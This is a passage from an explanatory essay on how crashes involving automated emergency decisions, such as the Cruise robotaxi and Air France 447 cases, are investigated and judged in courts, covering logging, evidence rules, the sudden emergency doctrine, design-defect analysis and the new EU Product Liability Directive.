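- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting.
- The Department of Justice agreed to defer prosecution for three years in return for a $500,000 criminal fine, a compliance programme and annual reports.

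The fines total about $2.1 million and were all for Cruise's reporting, not for how the car drove. SFist (2024) reported that Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, and that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

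### What to record

Reviewers could correct Cruise's account because the car had recorded more than its software had understood. For an automated emergency decision, a useful record contains:

- **Raw sensor data.** A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, although the software was not tracking them.
- **The machine's interpretation.** Without the entry for a side impact, investigators could not have explained why the car pulled over.
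- **The options it rejected.** These show whether the software considered staying where it was, and why it preferred to move.
- **The software version, with its maps and settings.** Engineers need the same program and the same faulty map to reproduce the decision.
- **The alerts it showed.** Reviewers can judge a remote worker fairly only if they know which images the worker received and when.
- **Human inputs.** The log should include every command and use of the controls, so that reviewers can tell an override from an automatic action.

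Records from different systems need synchronised clocks to show the order of events. Koopman found that the published timings place the Nissan's final stop anywhere from 0.2 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman to 0.4 seconds after. The Cruise car then paused for only 0.05 seconds. If its clock and the remote centre's had differed by 0.1 seconds, nobody could have told whether a command sent around that time came before or after the car moved off.

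Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that records of a single decision are not enough. They take their approach from English administrative law, in which courts usually examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. Their framework covers commissioning a system, building its model, using it to make decisions, and investigating those decisions. They had in mind decisions such as granting credit or welfare, but consider the approach relevant to algorithmic systems in general.

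For Cruise, commissioning records would show why the designers wanted a car to pull over after a side impact. Model-building records would show whether anyone had tested the software with a person under the car. The crash log is a record from the decision-making stage. Investigation records would show who received the full video, when, and what they passed on.

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because practice often departs from written procedure. Cruise had a plan for responding to serious crashes, but one employee said staff abandoned it that night as "too manually intensive". A reviewer who relied on the plan would have described steps that staff did not take.

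Recording everything can also make the important facts hard to find, and continuous video of a street invades the privacy of everyone on it. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will review them. A car could overwrite most of its data and permanently save only the minutes around an emergency, but it would have to detect that an emergency had occurred.

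ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, examines this difficulty through the "Molly problem". An unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, and nobody sees it. Most survey respondents expected such a car to stop, record the scene and call the police, but the car may do none of these if its software does not register the collision. A separate shock sensor would help by saving the data after any unusual jolt, even if the software had not registered a collision. In San Francisco, a bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors did.

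### Testing what should have been done

Even a complete record cannot directly show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Investigators can test an alternative in a simulator, but the result depends on what they let the participants know and when they start timing the response.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of birds after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) examined whether he could have reached a runway. In 15 usable simulator runs, pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed, and they landed safely in eight.

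The simulator pilots knew what was about to happen, whereas Sullenberger had to recognise the problem and choose a response. The investigators added a run with a 35-second delay before the turn back to LaGuardia to account for this, and the return failed. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB supported the decision to ditch. CBS News pointed out that Sullenberger also could not have known whether a return would succeed. Even with an immediate turn, the return failed in almost half the runs, and a crash in the city could have killed people on the ground.

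A single delayed run is weak evidence, and a ten-second delay might have given a different result. One later calculation found that the aircraft could have reached LaGuardia only if it had begun its approach within about 16 seconds of the bird strike. A fairer test would use many runs with a range of delays, preferably measured in pilots who were surprised by the failure, to show how the chance of success falls as the delay grows.

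The Cruise crash needs the same care. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman completely if it had begun braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. The time available for a decision therefore depends on which event should have prompted it:

| Event | Time before impact | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan could meet | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
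| The Nissan hits her | 2.9 s | 2.1 s |
| She separates from the Nissan | 1.17 s | 0.4 s |
| She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 0.78 s | None |

Exponent estimated that a driver takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her. That is plausible, but by its own figures, a driver with the same brakes who responded within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's collision would have stopped in time. Exponent also suggested that the software might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that collision, which seems inconsistent with its own braking calculation. The software did not command the brakes until 0.25 seconds before impact.

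Koopman objects that Exponent's analysis compares the car sometimes with a human driver and sometimes with a machine that reacts faster. Reviewers should choose the standard before they see the result, or report results for both. The choice matters less for the dragging, because Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

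### Keeping safety investigations apart from liability

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. It also requires countries to protect records such as witness statements and cockpit voice recordings, unless a competent authority decides that disclosure would do more good than harm.

The main argument for this separation is that witnesses speak more openly when their words are unlikely to be used against them. In the Cruise case, several contractors who had been at the scene or watching remotely declined to speak to Quinn Emanuel or did not reply. A company's lawyers could hardly promise them protection, though such a promise might not have persuaded them, since many had lost their jobs.

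The separation limits how others can use the safety investigation, but it does not prevent prosecutions. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company responsible for the airspace over Überlingen.

American law is particularly strict and bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. However, the agency's rules distinguish its conclusions from its investigators' factual reports, which claimants can use. Investigators may also testify about what they observed, but may not give their opinion of the cause. This partly answers critics who object that the law hides facts from victims, who may have to pay their own experts to repeat the work.

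The process still favours companies over victims. The NTSB lets airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations because it needs their technical knowledge, but excludes claimants and their lawyers. A likely defendant can therefore understand the evidence long before the people suing it. Publishing the factual material early would reduce this advantage without exposing confidential statements.

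In England, by contrast, the Court of Appeal allowed a claimant in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014) to rely on an Air Accidents Investigation Branch report about a fatal crash in a vintage biplane. The judge could decide how much weight to give it. Admitting such reports helps claimants who cannot afford their own investigation, but it may make witnesses more guarded.

### When the evidence comes from a computer

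Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this impractical for complex systems, and Parliament repealed the requirement. Courts now presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, so an engineer does not have to testify whenever a breathalyser reading or telephone bill is used as evidence.

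The Post Office's prosecutions of its branch managers, known as subpostmasters, showed how attempts to establish what happened can go wrong. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls in their branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases linked to the system. In 2019 the High Court found that defects in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

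The presumption was one cause, and the Post Office's failure to disclose known problems with Horizon was another. The two reinforced each other, because a defendant needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025, including how to treat complex software differently from routine devices. Unless legislation or a ruling from a higher court changes the law, the defence still has to raise evidence of a fault before the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable.

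Better access to evidence can help even when nobody fully understands the software. The Next Web's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) describes an Australian case about how the hotel booking company Trivago ranked its offers. The court set disclosure rules that protected the company's trade secrets, and both sides called experts. The consumer regulator's expert lacked full access to the system but still showed that it did not reliably put the best price first. The court fined Trivago A$44.7 million. Unlike a national regulator, however, most subpostmasters could not afford such experts.

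In the United States, a committee of the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The rule would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the machine applied those methods reliably to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The Supreme Court and Congress must have a chance to review the rule, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

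Opponents, including the Department of Justice, think the existing rules are adequate. Some also fear that the proposal would encourage parties to present a machine's conclusions without an expert the other side can question. Supporters reply that some parties will try this anyway, and that a judge should check the method first.

The Cruise crash suggests that a test of reliability would be more useful than a presumption that the computer was working properly. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault in the car that could have contributed to the crash. The computer was working as designed when it recorded a side impact that had not occurred. Under Rule 707, a party relying on that entry without an expert would have to show that the software could reliably locate a person too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect.

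## How closely courts should examine the machine's decision

Once a court has established what a machine did in an emergency, it needs a standard for judging the machine's decision. When people cause harm in an emergency, courts allow for how little time they had to think. Emergency software acts faster than any person, but its engineers may have spent years choosing the response.

### The taxi driver who jumped

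A well-known example of that allowance is *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.*, a New York case from 1941. A robber fleeing his victim got into a taxi and ordered the driver at gunpoint to drive. The driver set off, then braked hard and jumped out while the taxi was still rolling. The taxi injured a mother and her two small children, who sued the taxi company for negligence, according to Studybuddy Pro's *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co*. The court dismissed the claim. By 1993 the case appeared in at least five American textbooks (Richmond, 1993, *The Annotated Cordas*).

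According to Casebriefs' *Cordas v. Peerless Transp. Co*, what is reasonable and prudent depends on the circumstances in which the person acted. Jumping out of a moving taxi in a city street would normally be negligent, but this driver had a gun at his back and a few seconds to choose.

Lawyers call this rule the sudden emergency doctrine, and it has limits. LegalMatch's *Defenses to Tort Liability* lists three conditions: the situation arose suddenly and unexpectedly, the defendant did not cause it, and the defendant responded reasonably. In a New York decision published by Casemine, the court held that a driver who meets these conditions need not have shown the best judgment. In another, published by Law.co, the court noted that an emergency does not automatically free a driver from liability.

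In a case that resembles automatic emergency braking, a bus driver in New York stopped sharply to avoid a car that had cut in front, and a passenger fell and was hurt. The court ruled for the transit authority without a trial, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Emergency Doctrine Warranted Summary Judgment to Defendant Bus Company* (2013). Freeman (2022) explains in *The Emergency Doctrine Is Not Applicable in This Traffic Accident Case* that the doctrine did not apply to a driver with a water bottle stuck under the accelerator, because the driver had created the emergency.

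### Software that has already decided

Courts give people leeway in emergencies mainly because people have little time to think, and this reason does not apply to a machine. A carmaker can decide years in advance how its cars should respond when someone steps into the road, and can test the response thousands of times in simulation. If the software responds badly, neither panic nor lack of time to think explains it.

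A machine can still lack information or a safe option. No software can see a child hidden behind a van or stop a car in less distance than its brakes allow. Courts can take this into account without a special rule, by asking whether a better design could have avoided the harm.

Manufacturers can fairly argue that engineers cannot foresee every emergency when the event is truly strange. That defence is weak for the crash in Tempe, because Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which they do every day. The condition that defendants must not have created the emergency can also count against a machine. For example, the Cruise car in San Francisco accelerated towards a woman who was still crossing its lane.

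Planning an emergency response in advance raises the question of whether the resulting harm is intentional. *Crashing Into the Unknown* (Gurney, 2016) considers crashes in which a self-driving car cannot avoid harming someone and its software determines how it crashes. A cyclist hit because of a rule the manufacturer wrote might claim that the manufacturer intended the harm. Gurney rejects this claim because the programmers wrote the rule to reduce harm and did not know who would be harmed or when. Negligence and product liability fit such cases better.

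### What courts ask about police officers

American law on the use of force by police is a useful comparison, because officers act in seconds but train for emergencies beforehand. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a diabetic man hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in, and the man was injured during the stop. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and must allow for split-second decisions.

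Some lower courts went further and considered only the moment of danger. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the door sill and shot him dead. The lower courts in the case considered only the two seconds before the shots, when Felix was clinging to the moving car. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and required courts to consider all the circumstances, including earlier events. It did not decide whether courts should weigh an officer's own part in creating the danger against him.

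The two rulings are compatible. A court can examine a long period before an event while considering only what people knew at each point. For a machine, that period should include the design work. A court that reviewed only the last 1.2 seconds at Tempe would see a car that could no longer avoid Elaine Herzberg, and would miss the earlier classification errors and the engineering decisions behind them.

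The comparison has limits because *Graham* and *Barnes* interpret a constitutional rule that applies to officials, not manufacturers. *Graham* also allows for the effect of tense and uncertain conditions on an officer's judgement, and an engineer at a desk does not work under those conditions.

### Judging a braking threshold

Product liability law applies more directly. Porter Wright's *Product Liability* (2018) explains that the law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A car has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the intended design, for example because a worker fitted a camera crookedly. If the software worked as intended and still hurt someone, the dispute is usually about the design.

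In many American states, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts compare the harm the alternative would prevent with its cost and any new dangers it would create. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is hard to apply to software when consumers do not know how it works.

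Suppose a manufacturer sells a million cars that constantly estimate the chance of a collision and brake hard when the estimate passes a threshold. The engineers are considering three thresholds, with these invented results each year:

| Braking threshold | Serious crashes prevented | Serious crashes caused | Net crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 10 | 590 |
| 70% | 800 | 40 | 760 |
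| 50% | 900 | 200 | 700 |

If all these crashes do equal harm, 70% is the best of the three thresholds. But suppose a car with that threshold estimates an 80% chance of hitting what is actually a shadow. It brakes, and the vehicle behind runs into it. The injured driver can prove that a 90% threshold would have prevented the crash. Someone hit by an identical car that estimated a 60% chance of a collision and did not brake can prove that a 50% threshold would have prevented that crash. If such proof were enough to win, the manufacturer would lose both cases despite having chosen the safest of the three.

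A court therefore has to compare the results for all the cars. Raising the threshold to 90% would avoid 30 crashes a year from spurious braking but allow 200 others. One crash is also poor evidence of the error rate, since some crashes would happen at any of the three thresholds. If the manufacturer had predicted 40 crashes from spurious braking and 200 occurred, the claimant would have a much stronger case.

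The best threshold also depends on how serious the crashes are. Lowering it from 70% to 50% prevents another 100 crashes but causes another 160, which is worthwhile if a crash caused by spurious braking does less than 62.5% as much harm as one that braking prevents. Expert evidence about injuries in rear-end collisions could therefore decide the case.

A design can be defective even if it uses the best threshold. Suppose a better sensor costing $50 a car would prevent 850 crashes a year and cause only 15, resulting in 75 fewer crashes a year than under the 70% threshold. If the cars last ten years, the manufacturer could have prevented 750 more serious crashes for $50 million, or about $67,000 each. A court could reasonably find the design defective for lacking the sensor.

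One accident can be enough to reveal a defect if the records show a specific mistake that engineers could have fixed cheaply. Uber's software unnecessarily disregarded a pedestrian's previous positions whenever it reclassified her. A court can see without fleet statistics that this made the software's predictions worse.

### Reasons for deference

Hindsight is the best-documented reason for courts to be cautious. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), participants considered whether a city should take a precaution against flooding a riverside property. Among those who judged the evidence as if at a planning hearing, without knowing the outcome, 24% wanted the precaution. Among those who judged similar evidence as if at a trial after a flood, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. A version of the trial designed to reduce hindsight bias did not significantly change the result.

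A manufacturer could therefore make a choice that most people would have approved and still lose in court. Human defendants face the same problem, so it does not justify special deference to machines. Design cases also offer a partial remedy. Later events do not change the manufacturer's pre-sale test results, so a court can ask which threshold those results supported before it hears about the crash.

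Another reason for deference is that judges and jurors rarely know how sensors or prediction software work, while the engineers have spent years on them. But judges can appoint or hear experts, and they can compare two designs' test results without knowing how to build either. Courts also do not have to accept an industry's usual practice as adequate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

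Manufacturers also argue that courts should not contradict a regulator that has considered the same design. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several ways of protecting people. Many states also generally do not impose liability if the manufacturer took reasonable care and the product meets state-of-the-art safety standards, according to *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019), by the law firm Skadden.

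Regulatory approval is good evidence about the situations that the regulator tested but little evidence about others. The regulator may also have relied on the manufacturer's assumptions, as the FAA did with MCAS. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and under federal law compliance does not by itself free them from liability.

The last argument for deference is that lawsuits may deprive the public of useful safety features. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, point out that because self-driving cars can avoid more collisions than human drivers can, a claimant can argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. In December 2017 a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving car operated by General Motors in San Francisco. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, but he sued and the company settled.

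Manufacturers might then pay more even if their cars crash less often. Suppose human-driven cars have 1,000 serious crashes a year and manufacturers pay for 50 of them. If self-driving cars reduce the total to 200 but manufacturers pay for 150 of those, their costs triple.

However, drivers and their insurers used to pay for the other 950 crashes and now pay for only 50. Buyers could pay more for the car, less for insurance and still save money, provided that payments roughly match the harm. If the average payment per crash rose fivefold, the whole saving would be gone. In the *Benavides* case, punitive damages raised Tesla's bill to 5.7 times its share of the compensation, so such awards could erase the saving if they became common. That risk is a better reason to limit punitive damages than to leave designs unexamined. American federal courts also protect improvements by barring claimants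 from using a safety feature added after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective.

### How judges treat a self-driving taxi

Courts may also be biased against machines. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, from several American states, the federal courts and Canada. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either a human driver or the sensors of a self-driving car. They also read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

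Of these judges, 531 received a version in which the pedestrian was jaywalking and glancing at her phone, and divided the fault between her and the taxi. The other 436 received one in which the taxi company had accepted full liability, and set damages for pain and suffering:

| | Self-driving taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who gave the taxi at least half the fault | 67% | 51% |
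| Mean damages | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median damages | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A nine-point difference in fault can determine whether a pedestrian receives any money. In the states involved, a pedestrian who is more than 50% at fault gets nothing. If her losses were $100,000, a judge who put 52% of the fault on the taxi would award her $52,000, while one who put 43% on it would award her nothing.

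The difference in fault may not be entirely due to bias. A judge may reasonably be more forgiving of a driver dazzled for an instant than of a company that could have tested its sensors for glare. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that this could explain the difference. The reasoning resembles that behind the sudden emergency doctrine, which protects the driver but not the engineers.

The higher average damages for the self-driving taxi are harder to defend, because the injury was the same and the company had accepted liability. The median award was the same in both versions, so the typical judge did not award more. The averages differed because of awards at the extremes. Nine judges awarded nothing in the self-driving version, compared with 21 in the human-driver version, and more judges awarded at least a million dollars when the taxi was self-driving. Republican judges awarded an average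 of $365,000 in the self-driving version and $172,000 in the human-driver version, while the difference among Democratic judges was small.

Judges also treated human drivers unequally. Sixty percent assigned at least half the fault to the taxi when the driver was called Bonnie, compared with 43% when the driver was called Brad.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which people blamed a machine less than the driver who shared control of the car. Here the judges compared the taxi with a pedestrian, and the self-driving version had no driver to blame. A manufacturer may therefore benefit from putting a human supervisor in the car even if the supervisor adds little safety. Both kinds of experiment used short written cases, and a full trial might correct some first impressions.

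### Reasons for full review

The strongest reason for examining a machine's decision closely is that people made it in advance, with time to collect data, compare alternatives and ask for advice. The taxi driver in *Cordas* did not have that time. Even with that time, engineers have to choose a threshold without knowing which emergencies will occur, so courts should hold them only to what they could have known before the accident.

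Careful planning can hurt a manufacturer in court. Marchant and Bazzi list a manufacturer's own cost-benefit analysis among the things that make jurors less sympathetic. A claimant's lawyer would want a jury to see the table of braking thresholds above, because it predicts 40 serious crashes and recommends accepting them. If juries punish that calculation, companies will still have to choose a threshold, but they will have a reason not to write down how they chose it. Judges could reduce the problem by telling juries that weighing risks in this way is part of careful design.

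A design choice also affects every car in the fleet. Unlike a taxi driver, faulty software can repeat a mistake in a million cars until somebody changes it, so one well-founded judgment can prevent many accidents. But an unfounded judgment can also affect the whole fleet. If a verdict about spurious braking led the manufacturer in the example to raise its threshold from 70% to 90%, there would be 170 more serious crashes a year. The people who would be hurt do not appear at the trial, because nobody knows who they are.

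The manufacturer holds most of the evidence. An injured claimant usually has no access to the software, the logs or the alternatives the system rejected, so a court that defers to the machine's decision without examining this evidence is accepting the manufacturer's account. Manufacturers reply that disclosure is expensive and can reveal trade secrets to competitors. Courts can address both concerns by limiting what a claimant may request and who may see it.

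These arguments support having courts review the design closely, making allowance for what its makers could not have known but not for how fast the machine had to act. The proceedings after two air disasters show how hard this can be.

### After Überlingen

In Barcelona, relatives of passengers killed in the Überlingen collision sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American companies behind the aircraft's TCAS units. Part of the dispute was about the system's ability to reverse its orders. When the Tupolev descended against its order to climb, the Boeing's unit could in principle have changed its order from "descend" to "climb". Instead it issued an order to descend faster. European researchers had identified a weakness in the reversal logic before the collision. Spanish courts held the companies liable, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld their liability in 2015.

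Although the original orders were sound, a design can still be defective if it responds badly when pilots disobey. But reversing an order is also risky. The Tupolev's pilot briefly pulled back on the controls during the descent. If he had then climbed just as the Boeing's crew received a new order to climb, the reversal could have caused the collision. As with a braking threshold, a fair assessment would compare all the collisions a reversal rule would prevent with all those it would cause. A later version of TCAS improved the reversal logic.

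In 2006 a court in Konstanz, Germany, held the German state liable to Bashkirian Airlines for the Swiss air navigation company's mistakes. It reasoned that controlling German airspace was a state task that Germany had not validly transferred to the company. Germany appealed, and the parties later settled.

The Swiss criminal case concerned how managers had run the control centre. Prosecutors charged eight employees of the company, and in 2007 the court gave three managers suspended prison sentences, fined a fourth employee and acquitted the others. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision had killed the controller who had been on duty when it happened.

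### Air France 447

The criminal case over Air France 447 took much longer. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and returned control to the pilots. They let the aircraft stall, and it hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard.

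The machine also gave the pilots misleading signals. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning returned.

CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports that French safety investigators found in 2012 that the crew had caused the stall by mishandling the sensor problem. Prosecutors focused on what Airbus and Air France had done in the years before the crash. According to the Paris appeal court's chronology (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, a higher court sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter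 and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

The two courts disagreed mainly about causation. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reported that the trial judge listed four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, but found no definite link to the crash. The appeal court held that a company can be guilty if its fault contributed to an accident, even if that fault was not the only cause. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* quotes the appeal court's view that the faults had to be considered together, because their accumulation created the situation that led to the deaths.

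In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris set out four faults by Airbus:

- The cockpit display did not explain the cause of the failure. A general message in the first seconds would have helped the crew respond correctly.
- Airbus did not introduce its stall recovery procedure until after the accident. The court's experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
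- It rated the probe failure as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed the regulator to ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about the icing.

The court found that Air France had not trained its pilots for the situation and had not made enough use of reports from crews who had faced it in 2008 and 2009.

All these faults predate the flight, so the sudden emergency doctrine would have helped the companies little even if French law had such a rule. By the day of the crash, Airbus knew of 20 icing incidents at high altitude. In its defence, none of them had ended in a crash, which made a rating of "major" look more reasonable than it does now. But Airbus had months to act on those incidents, far longer than the minutes the pilots had.

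The court's claim that a better message or procedure would have let the crew respond correctly is harder to prove. The crew ignored or misunderstood other information, including a stall warning that sounded many times. Simulator tests comparing how surprised pilots respond with and without the proposed message would have been better evidence than a judge's estimate.

The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that nobody could reproach the pilots for anything. Air France and Airbus could be guilty even if the pilots were also at fault, because the court's reasoning requires only that the companies' faults contributed to the crash. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which is hard to reconcile with the safety investigators' findings.

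Both companies appealed to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews the law and not the facts. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus pointed out that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Prosecutors had recommended an acquittal at the first trial and then a conviction on appeal. Over seventeen years of review, judges and prosecutors had reached different conclusions from largely the same evidence.

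### The new European rules on defective products

A new EU Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to get evidence and to win when that evidence remains unclear. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI. As before, the claimant need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

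A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. For a car that braked on an empty road, this might include its sensor data, the software's estimates and the test results used to set its braking threshold. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, since few claimants could interpret millions of lines of log data. The manufacturer can ask for relevant evidence from the claimant too. American courts have long ordered broad disclosure before trial, but in many European countries claimants could obtain much less.

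The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions applies:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If the product is very complex and proving the case remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely.

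The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the earlier example, someone hurt when a car brakes for a shadow might argue that the braking was an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer could answer with evidence that its threshold prevented 20 times as many serious crashes as it caused, and that no reasonable change would have done better. Whether that evidence is enough will depend on how courts apply the directive's general test, which is whether the product offers the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court that gives most weight to what people are entitled to expect could find the car defective even though its threshold was the safest available.

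Companies keep some protection against hindsight. A product is not defective just because a better one later goes on sale. Manufacturers can also generally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although countries may restrict this defence. This period can extend beyond the sale, because manufacturers remain responsible for software updates under their control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A carmaker that learns from its fleet that a threshold is wrong therefore cannot rely only on what it knew when it sold the car.
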